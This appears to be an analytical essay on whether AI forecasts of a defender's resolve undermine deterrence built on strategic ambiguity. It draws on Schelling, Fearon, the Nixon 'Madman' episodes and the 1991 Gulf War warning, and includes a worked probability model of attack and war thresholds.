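# Does AI Prediction of Adversary Decisions Weaken Deterrence Based on Strategic Ambiguity?

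## How uncertainty can deter

Deterrence means preventing an action by making a rival expect to lose more than it would gain. For example, a government may keep an army on its border so that a neighbor expects to lose more by invading than the land is worth. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) described deterrence as influencing another party's choices by influencing his expectations of how we will behave. A rival who gets better at predicting the response may therefore become easier or harder to deter. Artificial intelligence (AI) may improve such predictions, and the threats that seem most exposed are those that governments have deliberately left vague.

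### Basic terms

The challenger is the state considering an attack, and the defender is the state whose possible response might prevent it. A defender's resolve is its actual willingness to respond if challenged. A bluff is a threat the defender would not carry out. The political scientist Brett Benson points out in *Constructing International Security* that few people doubt a leader's resolve to defend his or her own country. It is much harder to believe that the same leader would go to war for another country while his or her own is safe.

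Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving a rival unsure whether, when or how one would respond. In 1954 Communist China began shelling Quemoy, a small island the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan held just off the mainland coast. The United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement", so Beijing could not be sure whether the United States would defend Quemoy. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called this "deterrence by uncertainty".

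Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis sees an advantage in striking first. Schelling illustrated its absence with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. In Schelling's numerical version, each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, −0.5 if the other side attacks alone, and 0 if both attack. If *p* is the probability that the other side attacks, waiting scores 1 − 1.5*p* on average and attacking scores 0.5 − 0.5*p*, so waiting is better as long as *p* is below one half. Schelling found that in such a game small fears do not gradually reinforce each other, but either change nothing or make attack certain. With these scores, a forecast that moved one side's estimate of *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 would be enough to make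 it attack.

### Why governments leave threats vague

Leaders rarely make clear threats, even though a clear threat would seem to deter better than a vague one. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 and found that leaders almost always try to keep their options open. They also cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no case of a threat binding a government that was not already committed. Leaders warned of unspecified "grave consequences" far more often than they named a military response. They avoid commitment because they are still finding out during a crisis how much the other side cares, and locking themselves in too early would lead to unnecessary wars. Vague wording also makes it easier to back down, since a leader can later say that the rival's action was not the kind he had warned about. The few clear ultimatums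 almost always came from leaders who were resolved to fight. A forecaster can therefore learn much more from an ultimatum than from a vague warning, because leaders with very different levels of resolve issue vague warnings.

Ambiguity can also deter without a binding promise. In 1912, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, said that Britain could not commit to fighting alongside France against Germany in all circumstances, but would not promise Germany that it would stay out either. Germany therefore had to consider the possibility that Britain would intervene.

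Uncertainty can also restrain an ally. A country that is sure of protection may provoke its enemy, a problem economists call moral hazard. Eisenhower's officials worried that a firm promise over the offshore islands would let the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, drag the United States into a war on the Chinese mainland. Similar reasoning lies behind American policy on Taiwan today. Benson counted 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to an ally, and 46 of them created no automatic obligation to fight.

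The usual objection to ambiguity is that the rival may guess wrong. Many historians hold that Grey's refusal to commit himself either way in July 1914 let several governments, including Germany's, act on mistaken beliefs about what Britain would do. Critics have said much the same about mixed American signals before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both claims are hard to test because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. In *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2006) used a game-theoretic model of a challenger, a defender and the defender's ally to study the British case. They found that the defender's best strategy is to support the ally only with some probability, unless the ally can credibly threaten to break off the relationship. But this partial commitment never deters a challenger who would rather fight than back down, as they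 think Germany would have in 1914, and it sometimes fails to deter a more hesitant one. Ambiguity can therefore be the defender's best choice in the model and still end in war, though this result depends on the preferences they assume, notably that the defender cares little about the dispute itself but would fight to avoid losing the ally.

### What the rival is unsure about

Better forecasts might prevent some of these wrong guesses. How many they prevent depends on whether the uncertainty comes from a decision that the leader has made and hidden, a decision that he has not yet made, or events that no leader controls. President Richard Nixon's attempts in 1969 to frighten North Vietnam into concessions involved all three. Documents that accompany the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the “Madman”* (2023) contain much of the record.

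In April 1969 the US Navy planned mine-laying exercises to create a "state of indecision" in Hanoi about whether Washington was going to mine North Vietnam's ports. Hanoi was uncertain because it did not know that Nixon had ordered a ruse. A forecaster trying to uncover a hidden decision needs evidence of the decision itself, such as an intercepted order, an informant, or the absence of some preparation that a real operation would require. Finding such evidence is ordinary intelligence work, and software that can sift through more of it may help. But the evidence can mislead. Two US Senate investigators who discovered the drills in the Philippines worried that they pointed to a real escalation.

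When the ruse failed, the White House asked for a real plan. In July, Navy officers drafted one, called Duck Hook, to mine Haiphong harbor. By September planners had added bombing, and one report included two options for using tactical nuclear weapons. Nixon had warned Hanoi that without a settlement by 1 November he would resort to "any means necessary". He called the operation off in October. He had told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that escalating around the time of the antiwar demonstrations of 15 October and 15 November might produce "horrible results".

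A spy who had copied every American document in September would not have found the answer, because the president had not yet decided. To predict a decision before it is made, a forecaster needs a model of what the leader values, how he has chosen before, and whom he listens to. The forecaster must also predict the circumstances in which the leader will choose, which in this case included the American antiwar movement. Schelling added that a decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies happen to be finished, and how forcefully particular advisers speak. Sometimes the decision is made by a subordinate who would not choose as the president would. For these reasons, he concluded that no government has a firm plan for every important contingency, even among those it can foresee.

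War might also start without a leader's decision, through a false alarm, a mechanical failure or an officer's panic. In October 1969, the Pentagon's plans included flights by nuclear-armed bombers over the Arctic Circle. One could have crashed, or a radar crew could have misread its course, whatever Nixon intended. Even a perfect model of a leader's choices would not predict such events. A forecaster would need to know how often warning systems err, what local commanders might do under pressure, and how the forces of both sides would react to each other. Such accidents are rare, so there is little data to learn from, and the most one could hope for is a probability.

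### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling built a theory of deterrence on uncertainty of this last kind. He began with the ordinary rule that a defender must threaten that it will act, not that it may. A defender that says "may" admits that it can still choose, so its rival can reason that, once the damage is done, the defender will prefer not to start a ruinous war. If the rival goes ahead and the defender does not respond, this reasoning looks right and the defender's next threat is weaker.

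The exception is a threat whose execution the threatener does not fully control. If one of two people in a rowing boat says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other will not believe it. If he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the threat is more convincing, because they could drown without his choosing it. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. States do something similar when they send troops into a disputed area, put forces on alert or fight a limited war, any of which makes a larger war somewhat more likely whether or not anyone wants it. Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope on which one may slip, where neither the person standing there nor the onlookers can tell exactly how great the risk is.

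The threatened risk of war can be small. A government that threatens certain all-out war and is defied must either start the war or lose its credibility. If it instead threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war, it can carry out the threat and still have a 95 percent chance of avoiding war. The threat doesn't lose its force if a challenger defies it and no war follows, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't prove the game is safe.

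In the purest version of the threat, Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and, with a fixed probability, sets off total war. Its owner tells the Russians the probability and demonstrates that he cannot stop the wheel until they meet his demands. The threat works even though the Russians know the exact odds and know that the owner does not want war. A challenger could therefore forecast the defender's wishes very accurately and still have good reason to hold back.

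Schelling therefore doubted the popular advice to "keep the enemy guessing". He thought it made sense only if "we are not trying to keep him guessing about our own motivation". A defender who merely declines to say what he would do may look like he is bluffing. He creates a real risk if his troops are so entangled that he himself is unsure whether he could avoid a fight. On this view, the ambiguity most open to AI prediction, a defender's silence about his intentions, was already the weaker deterrent.

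In real crises, unlike in the box, leaders decide whether to enter and can often find a way out. Schelling acknowledged that if a risky action is reversible, the rival may stand firm and wait for the other side to lose its nerve. A challenger with a good model of the defender could predict when that would happen, and so how much risk he would have to endure. The book itself offers little evidence for the theory and relies mainly on analogies. Schelling did say that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded precisely because it was risky, but he offered this as his own opinion. The danger also has to be real, so a defender who deters this way accepts some chance of the war he is trying to prevent.

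### Seeming mad

According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon called his idea the "Madman Theory" and wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with Communism, could not be restrained when angry, and had his hand on the nuclear button. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019) traces the modern argument to a 1959 lecture by Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst of nuclear strategy. Ellsberg later said he had meant the lecture as a warning about America's adversaries. In it, he described two ways a blackmailer might be "convincingly mad". He might seem so unpredictable that his victim sees at least a 1 percent chance of his taking any given action. Or he might be entirely predictable but have strange preferences, such as not minding the losses a war would bring.

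Schelling also wrote that being thought fully rational is not always an advantage. But the two threats depend on different beliefs. The madman's threat requires his rival to be wrong, or at least worried, about his state of mind, while the roulette box can deter even if both sides are sane and know it. Accurate prediction would therefore expose a leader who was only pretending to be mad, as Nixon was, but would not weaken the roulette box threat. It would even help a leader whose extreme preferences were genuine, because his rival would learn that he meant what he said.

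Nixon tested the idea after he dropped Duck Hook. From 13 to 30 October 1969, American bombers, carriers and missile submarines went through a secret worldwide nuclear alert that was supposed to alarm Moscow into putting pressure on Hanoi. Moscow showed no concern and may not even have noticed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. The alert is a poor test, however, because State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not establish definitively what it was for, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reported. Nixon did have some success in seeming mad. *When Negotiators Strive to Appear Unpredictable*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, recounts that the Soviet ambassador later left a meeting convinced that Nixon was "unhinged", but the concessions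 Nixon wanted did not follow.

McManus's *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021), the first large statistical test of whether a reputation for madness helps leaders, used news reports to measure which leaders had one. It found that such a reputation weakened general deterrence. In crises it sometimes hurt as well, though it may have helped under certain conditions. The likely reason for the harm is that a rival who gives in to a leader seen as mad cannot trust him not to make more demands.

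### The question

Uncertainty can deter, but it can also cause the wrong guesses that start wars. Some analysts therefore expect AI to help. *Algorithmic Stability*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that algorithms are likely to support deterrence to the extent that they reduce uncertainty. That is plausible if the challenger would otherwise have underestimated the defender. But if the defender is bluffing, only uncertainty deters the challenger, and accurate prediction removes it.

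It matters who is predicting what. In the main case, a challenger uses AI to forecast whether a defender will respond to a particular attack. A defender may also forecast whether the challenger will attack. In a crisis, each side may try to forecast whether the other is about to strike first, and these forecasts can affect crisis stability.

AI forecasts of a defender's response could affect how often challengers attack, how often the two sides fight, and how often defenders or their allies concede. These effects also need to be counted separately, because they need not all move in the same direction. A challenger who correctly predicts that the defender will not fight may attack without starting a war between them. He may also get what he wants without attacking, because a defender who knows that the challenger can tell he is bluffing will concede. If the challenger attacks on a wrong prediction,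 the two sides go to war.

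## A worked example of how forecasts change an uncertain threat

### Two opposed expectations

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Lead to War?* (2024), Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that AI could make bluffing much harder. American officials call their promises to defend allies in Asia "ironclad", but planners in Beijing or Pyongyang might discount those promises, and even the military moves that accompany them, if they thought AI tools could predict what Washington would really do.

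Cronin also allowed that AI might instead reinforce deterrence by showing a rival how dangerous a war would be, provided the data were good, though bad data might mislead the rival. As evidence of interest in the technology, he cited a December 2023 Chinese military research paper on experiments with commercial language models, and signs that North Korea uses machine learning to war-game artillery fire. Neither is evidence that a government relies on AI to predict whether a foreign leader would go to war, so his argument rests mainly on reasoning.

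The political scientist James Fearon gave reasons for a more hopeful view in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon imagined two players who can either agree on how to divide $100 or go to war. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both players are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

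One reason governments miss such deals is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to lie about them. A government that seems ready to fight gets better terms, so a rival learns little from its claim to be ready. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but three days earlier the German state secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

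Fearon stressed that ignorance alone does not explain such wars, because governments could in principle tell each other what they would fight for. But nobody can safely believe what the other side says. An AI forecast based on other evidence would not depend on the defender's honesty, so it might help where diplomacy fails. In Fearon's basic model, war does not occur when each side knows the other's strength and resolve.

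The view of war as a failure of bargaining is now standard. Lake and Wan (2025) describe in *Paradigm Shift* how it displaced older theories in widely used textbooks. Valerie Sticher's *War and peace in the age of AI* applies similar reasoning to AI and predicts that leaders will eventually have better information about their adversaries' intentions, despite the current worry about disinformation.

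Spy satellites offer some real-world evidence. *Spying from Space* (2021), by Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to get into military disputes with many casualties, according to a summary in *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a forum post from a research project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke attributed the effect to openness, because satellites make surprise attack difficult and would-be attackers know they are being watched.

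They contrasted this with a spy's discovery of a weakness in an enemy's defenses. If the spy's government reveals the discovery, the enemy repairs the weakness, so the government is tempted to keep the secret and use it in an attack. An AI forecast of a defender's resolve looks more like the spy's secret than like the satellite, since a challenger would have little reason to publish it. Satellites also photograph military equipment such as tanks, while a forecast of resolve estimates intentions. The study therefore supports the general idea that information can prevent wars, but only weakly supports the idea that forecasts of resolve would.

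Cronin and Fearon are also partly talking about different outcomes, since Cronin asks whether threats will still work and Fearon asks whether there will be a war. In Fearon's model, a fully informed challenger takes as much as it can without provoking a fight, which in the $100 example would be just under $70. Both arguments could therefore be right, because wars could become rarer while aggression succeeds more often.

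### The attack threshold

A small numerical example, invented here rather than taken from Cronin or Fearon, can show when each argument holds. It resembles a game from Ellsberg's March 1959 lecture, which the RAND Corporation reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). In Ellsberg's game, one side decides whether to comply with a threat or resist it, and the other then decides whether to punish resistance.

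Suppose a challenger is thinking of seizing an island that a defender has vaguely threatened to protect. If the challenger attacks and the defender yields, the challenger gains *G*. If the defender fights, there is a war and the challenger loses *L*. If the challenger stays at home, it gains and loses nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the defender would fight. An attack is then worth, on average,

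(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*.

This is positive when *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 40 and *L* = 60, the threshold is 40/100, or 0.4. The challenger attacks if it thinks the chance of opposition is below 40 percent, and otherwise holds back.

Resolved defenders and bluffers issue the same vague warnings, so the challenger cannot tell which kind it faces. But it knows how common each kind is, so the probability *q* it assigns to the defender fighting equals the true share of defenders who would fight.

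Now give the challenger an AI system that forecasts either "fight" or "yield". Its accuracy, *a*, is the probability that the forecast is right, and it is the same for both kinds of defender. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the defender will fight even though the forecast was "yield":

*q*(1 − *a*) / [*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*a*].

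The numerator is the probability that the defender would fight and the forecast is wrong. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the defender would yield and the forecast is right. By the same reasoning, the probability that the defender would fight after a forecast of "fight" is *qa* / [*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)].

### When ambiguity was working

If *q* = 0.5, a challenger without a forecast sees a 50 percent chance of opposition. This is above the threshold of 0.4, so the challenger does not attack. Half the defenders are bluffing, but their bluffs succeed because the challenger cannot tell them from the half who would oppose an attack.

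With these numbers, the chance of opposition after a "yield" forecast is 1 − *a*. A system with an accuracy of 0.55 leaves a 45 percent chance of opposition, which is still too high, so the challenger ignores the forecast. Once accuracy passes 0.6, the challenger attacks whenever the system forecasts "yield", which it does half the time.

War follows when the defender would have fought and the forecast was wrong, so its probability is 0.5(1 − *a*). The chance of war jumps from zero to almost 0.2 as accuracy passes 0.6, then falls to 0.1 at an accuracy of 0.8 and zero at an accuracy of 1. With perfect forecasts, the challenger attacks only bluffers, who lose the island without a fight.

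The challenger has a strong reason to use such a system, because the challenger's average gain rises from 0 at an accuracy of 0.6 to 10 at 0.8 and 20 at 1. Bluffers lose more often as accuracy improves. A resolved defender was never attacked before. Now it is attacked one time in five at an accuracy of 0.8, and it is safe again only when the forecasts are perfect.

In this case, Cronin is right that prediction undermines the threat, and it does so well before it is perfect. Fearon's reasoning applies once prediction is perfect, when war disappears. Before that point, better information creates a risk of war where there was none, because the challenger is confident enough to attack but is still sometimes wrong.

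Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) found a similar danger in a more elaborate model in *Learning When to Fight*. One state makes a final offer to another, which can first pay to learn privately how strong it would be in a war. If the cost is too high, the second state stays uninformed and accepts the offer. If the cost is low, it always learns, and fights only when it expects to get more from war than from the offer. War is most likely when the cost is moderate, partly because the first state can't tell whether the second is informed and may make an offer that an uninformed opponent rejects. The parallel is loose, since the second state learns about itself, not its opponent, but in both models a partial improvement in information can be worse than none.

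### When ambiguity was failing

If *q* = 0.3, the chance of opposition is below the threshold, so without a forecast the challenger always attacks. It faces a war 30 percent of the time and takes the island unopposed the other 70 percent.

Without a forecast, the challenger now always attacks, so a forecast can only deter it. At an accuracy of 0.8, the chance of opposition after a "fight" forecast is 0.24/0.38, or about 63 percent, and the challenger does not attack. After a "yield" forecast, the chance is 0.06/0.62, or about 10 percent, and it attacks. The overall chance of attack falls from 1 to 0.62, and the chance of war falls from 0.3 to 0.06. To have any effect, the forecast needs an accuracy of about 0.61, slightly higher than before.

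| Forecast accuracy | Attack (*q* = 0.5) | War (*q* = 0.5) | Attack (*q* = 0.3) | War (*q* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.56 | 0.105 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

In this case, nearly everyone gains. The challenger avoids most of the wars it would otherwise have fought, and resolved defenders are much safer. Even bluffers do a little better at an accuracy of 0.8, because the system misclassifies one in five of them as fighters. They lose that protection if the forecasts become perfect, and the challenger then takes the island without a war as often as it would have without forecasts.

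The benefit is even larger if the challenger began with a mistaken belief, as Germany did about Russia in 1914. Suppose the challenger thinks the chance of opposition is 0.3 when it is actually 0.6. Without a forecast, it attacks and has a 60 percent chance of war. With a forecast of accuracy 0.8, it attacks only after a "yield" forecast, and the chance of war drops to 12 percent.

Whether forecasts would reduce the number of wars depends on how common the two situations are. At an accuracy of 0.8, forecasts raise the chance of war by 0.1 when *q* is 0.5 and lower it by 0.24 when *q* is 0.3. If every case were one of these two, forecasts would reduce the number of wars as long as ambiguity was already failing in more than about 29 percent of cases. But for a vague threat that has kept the peace for decades, the first situation (*q* = 0.5) seems more likely, unless the rival never much wanted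 to attack. Fearon's optimism applies best to threats that challengers already disbelieve.

Gibilisco and colleagues also qualify that optimism. In their model, more uncertainty usually means more war, but it can mean less war when the uncertainty is large and mostly concerns a state's own costs of fighting. Uncertainty about which side would win does not have this effect. A defender's resolve depends heavily on what it thinks a war would cost, so uncertainty about resolve is closer to the kind that can sometimes keep the peace.

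### When the challenger trusts a poor forecast

The example so far assumes that the challenger knows how accurate its system is, but Cronin's argument does not require this. He wrote of an adversary who *believes* he has perfect insight, and warned that heavy reliance on AI could produce "false confidence".

Suppose again that *q* = 0.5, but that the system's true accuracy is 0.55 and the challenger believes it is 0.9. If the challenger knew the true accuracy, it would ignore the system and there would be no war. But when the forecast is "yield", the challenger thinks the chance of opposition is only 10 percent and attacks. The real chance is 45 percent. Since half the forecasts are "yield", the probability of war rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.225. The challenger expects an average gain of 15 from relying on the system but loses an average of 2.5.

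The challenger decides whether to attack based on how accurate it believes the system is, but how often an attack leads to war depends on the system's true accuracy. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous when the system is barely better than a coin toss. If the system really were 0.9 accurate, the chance of war would be only 0.05.

Overconfidence also makes it harder for the defender to correct the mistake. Fearon explained that a resolved government can make itself believed by doing something a bluffer would usually avoid, such as mobilizing troops. Suppose resolved defenders mobilize three times as often as bluffers do. A challenger who knew that the accuracy was 0.55 would raise its estimate of opposition from 45 to 71 percent if it saw troops mobilize after a "yield" forecast. The overconfident challenger raises its estimate from 10 to 25 percent, which is still below the threshold,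 and attacks anyway. The defender would have to send a much stronger signal, and Fearon noted that the signals governments find convincing often carry a real risk of war.

There are reasons to expect such errors. Syed Ali Abbas of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad argues that AI may increase leaders' confidence faster than it makes war predictable, because a ranking or a percentage can hide how weak the evidence behind it is. He adds that a state may be able to calculate the physical effects of a strike quite precisely while knowing much less about how the adversary will respond. A leader who has seen accurate forecasts of physical effects may put too much trust in forecasts of the adversary's response.

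A government would correct the mistake only slowly through experience. It can compare AI forecasts with the results of many elections or troop movements, and published tests give some idea of how well AI systems do on political questions, but it will rarely see a particular foreign leader decide whether to go to war. A system that is right 55% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of getting three such decisions right in a row, which might look like an excellent record. The theory of war as failed bargaining usually assumes that leaders reason correctly from what they know, so it is little help here. Lake and Wan call doubts about leaders' rationality the major challenge to the theory.

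False confidence can also make war less likely if the challenger would otherwise have been certain to attack. With *q* = 0.3, the challenger would attack every time without a forecast, and the chance of war would be 0.3. If it puts the same undeserved trust in the same poor system, it holds back whenever the forecast is "fight", and the chance of war falls to 0.135. The challenger does worse than if it had ignored the system, because it passes up many chances to take the island unopposed.

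### Nuclear stakes

Suppose a war would be nuclear, and the challenger would lose 960 instead of 60. The threshold falls to 40/1,000, or 4 percent. A challenger who thinks the chance of opposition is higher than that will leave the island alone, so a defender's threat can work even if it is very probably a bluff.

If *q* is 0.5, a forecast must now be more than 96 percent accurate before the challenger will act on it. A much larger loss therefore protects ambiguity against all but extremely accurate forecasts. The protection is weaker if the threat was doubtful to begin with, as promises to use nuclear weapons on behalf of an ally often are. If the challenger initially sees only a 20 percent chance of opposition, a forecast that is about 86 percent accurate is enough.

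High stakes also make overconfidence more damaging. If *q* is 0.5, a challenger that thinks its system is 97 percent accurate, when it is really 80 percent accurate, will attack half the time. This creates a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, and the challenger loses 80 on average, twice the island's value of 40.

The example can also quantify the kind of risk in Schelling's roulette box. Suppose the challenger knows for certain that the defender would choose to yield, but an attack would still have a 4 percent chance of setting off a nuclear war through an accident or a panicking officer. Attacking is then worth 0.96 × 40 − 0.04 × 960, which is zero. At 4 percent or above, even a challenger with a perfect forecast has nothing to gain from attacking, so Schelling's one-in-twenty threat, a 5 percent risk, would be enough to deter it.

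The two kinds of risk also add up. If an attack has a 2 percent chance of causing an accidental war, the challenger can accept only about a 2 percent chance that its forecast of the defender's choice is wrong, so the required accuracy rises from 0.96 to about 0.98. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, models this type of dispute, in which neither state cares enough about the prize to start a nuclear war deliberately, but both may be willing to fight a conventional war that could lead to one.

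AI might weaken this kind of deterrence too if it could measure the risk of accidents. A challenger who feared a 10 percent risk and learned it was 1 percent would no longer have a reason to hold back. But a challenger who had ignored the risk would become more cautious after learning it was 10 percent.

### What the example leaves out

The defender in the example never reacts. In practice, a government that suspects its rival of using AI forecasts can hide or falsify the evidence the forecasts depend on, or give up bluffing and make firmer commitments. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* concludes for this reason that better prediction may not leave states with fewer secrets, since states want better deals as well as to avoid war. If the defender made the forecasts less accurate without the challenger noticing, the challenger would have the false confidence described above.

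Any forecaster's accuracy may also be limited. Lake and Wan point out that if states cannot learn each other's private information, outside observers cannot either, which makes the outbreak of war unpredictable. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) developed this argument. AI could overcome this limit only if a defender's resolve left traces in speeches, budgets, troop movements or past decisions that its leaders failed to conceal.

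The example treats the crisis as a one-time event. Fearon noted that a government may choose a costly war now because a concession would lead other rivals to think it unwilling to fight, and that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A defender who knows that a rival's system has classed it as likely to yield has an extra reason to fight, if only to change the next forecast. If the defender did fight for that reason, the forecast would be wrong partly because the challenger acted on it.

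Knowing everything about a rival's present intentions does not remove every cause of war either. Fearon showed that a state in decline may attack a rising rival even when both know each other's strength and motives, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Accurate forecasts of those demands would not make the promise credible. If the challenger and the defender disagree about who would win, a forecast of the defender's willingness to fight addresses only part of their disagreement. In 1904, for example, Russian leaders were almost certain they would defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once.

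The challenger in the example fears only opposition to its own attack, but in a nuclear crisis it may also fear that the other side will strike first. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Ellsberg defined the "critical risk" as the probability of an enemy strike at which a government would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. An estimate above this threshold leads the challenger to attack, whereas an estimate of opposition above the island threshold leads it to hold back.

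In Schelling's burglar game, the critical risk, above which a leader strikes first, is one half. Suppose a leader with the game's payoffs thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy is about to strike, and then receives an AI warning of attack. If the system is less than 80 percent accurate, the leader waits. At 90 percent accuracy, the warning raises the estimated risk to 69 percent and the leader strikes. About 31 percent of such warnings would be false. Before any warning arrives, the leader therefore has an 8 percent chance of receiving a false one and starting a war against an enemy who was not going to attack.

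Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. He found that even in July 1914, when European leaders exaggerated that advantage, it became a concern only late in the crisis and competed with political reasons to wait. He thought this advantage was more likely to make other disputes harder to settle. Ellsberg proposed making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, for example by putting missiles on submarines, so that neither side would gain much by striking first. If that raised the critical risk from 0.5 to 0.9, the same leader would strike only if the warning came from a system more than 97 percent accurate.

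## The American warning to Iraq in 1991

The defender in the worked example has already decided whether it will fight, so an adversary with a good enough forecast can learn what it decided. In January 1991 the United States gave Iraq a vague warning, and there is unusually good evidence of what both governments were thinking. American leaders described their private decisions in memoirs, and after the 2003 invasion American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers.

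### The letter

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the UN Security Council authorized a US-led coalition to drive the Iraqis out if they had not left by 15 January 1991. Iraq had a large stock of chemical weapons and had often used them in its war with Iran in the 1980s. On 9 January, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva, bringing a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. Aziz refused to deliver it. Bush's press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater (1991), released the text three days later because newspapers had published an earlier version.

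Bush wrote that he wanted to "eliminate any uncertainty or ambiguity" about what the United States was prepared to do. He clearly demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait completely or face war. He also warned Saddam against the use of chemical or biological weapons, the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and terrorism against any member of the coalition. If Saddam ordered such acts, Bush wrote, the American people would "demand the strongest possible response". He threatened Iraq with "a terrible price" but did not say what it would be.

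In person, Baker also told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, Americans would demand vengeance and had "the means to exact it", and that the United States would then aim to eliminate the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. The political scientist Scott Sagan noted in *The Commitment Trap* (2000) that Baker threatened the regime clearly but was reluctant even to say the words "nuclear weapons". Baker later wrote that he had "deliberately left the impression" that a chemical or biological attack could bring tactical nuclear retaliation. He called the policy "calculated ambiguity", and the Clinton administration kept it. In 1998 Secretary of Defense William Cohen said that it left potential attackers "unsure of what our response would be".

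### What Bush had decided

Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote in their joint memoir that at Camp David on 24 December 1990 they had discussed a possible Iraqi chemical attack. Nobody proposed using nuclear weapons, and Bush rejected them even as retaliation for chemical or biological attacks. Baker recalled the same decision but mentioned only chemical attacks. The accounts also differ on what the Americans let Iraq believe. Bush and Scowcroft wrote that they avoided even unspoken nuclear threats, because it is "bad practice to threaten something you have no intention of carrying out". This is hard to reconcile with Baker's description of what he did in Geneva.

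If the memoirs are right, an accurate forecast of Bush would have exposed the nuclear part of the threat as a bluff, leaving it no deterrent effect. Iraq had reason to suspect this even without AI. The book chapter *Iraq versus the United States* cites a *Los Angeles Times* story of 2 October 1990 in which military officials said there were no plans to use nuclear weapons even after a chemical or biological attack. On 1 February, Vice President Dan Quayle said he could not imagine Bush deciding to use them "under any circumstances", then added that one never rules options out. Other officials suggested the opposite. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American forces, said the "rules of this campaign" would probably change. A Marine general, Walter Boomer, promised "something terrible" and later admitted that he had made it up. Anyone forecasting from public statements would have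 had to guess which speakers knew what the president intended.

The rest of the threat seemed much more credible. On 15 January Bush signed a secret directive, the White House's *Responding to Iraqi Aggression in the Gulf* (1991), which authorized an attack with conventional forces. It also stated that any of the three forbidden acts would make replacing Iraq's leaders "an explicit objective" of the United States. Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in February, but *Operation Desert Storm* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) notes that the United States still decided not to try to replace the regime. The directive would therefore have misled an Iraqi spy who obtained it, even though it was about the best evidence of American intentions he could have hoped for.

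### Whether the warning worked

Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons against the coalition, and several Iraqi officials said it held back for fear of nuclear retaliation. General Wafiq al-Samarrai, the head of military intelligence, recalled telling Saddam that the Americans would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. Aziz gave UN officials a similar explanation in 1995, according to The Spokesman-Review. So did Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programs, who defected that year. *Nuclear Threats During the Gulf War* (Pike, 1998) includes his testimony.

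Sagan doubted such accounts because by 1995 Iraq's government could win sympathy abroad by presenting itself as a victim of nuclear threats. It could also tell its own commanders it had held back to spare the Iraqi people, which sounded better than admitting that its leaders feared for themselves. Kamel had less reason to protect the government he had just fled. But Sagan also noted that Bush had threatened the same response to all three acts, and that Iraq still burned the oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks on American targets.

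The oil fires are an imperfect test, because Baker's spoken warning had linked the removal of the regime specifically to chemical and biological weapons. Iraqi leaders may have judged that burning oil was less dangerous. On 13 January Saddam told an aide that decisions about blowing up the oil installations could be made "according to the situation" in the field, but he kept much closer control of the chemical weapons. The fires also had an immediate military use, because the smoke would hamper coalition aircraft.

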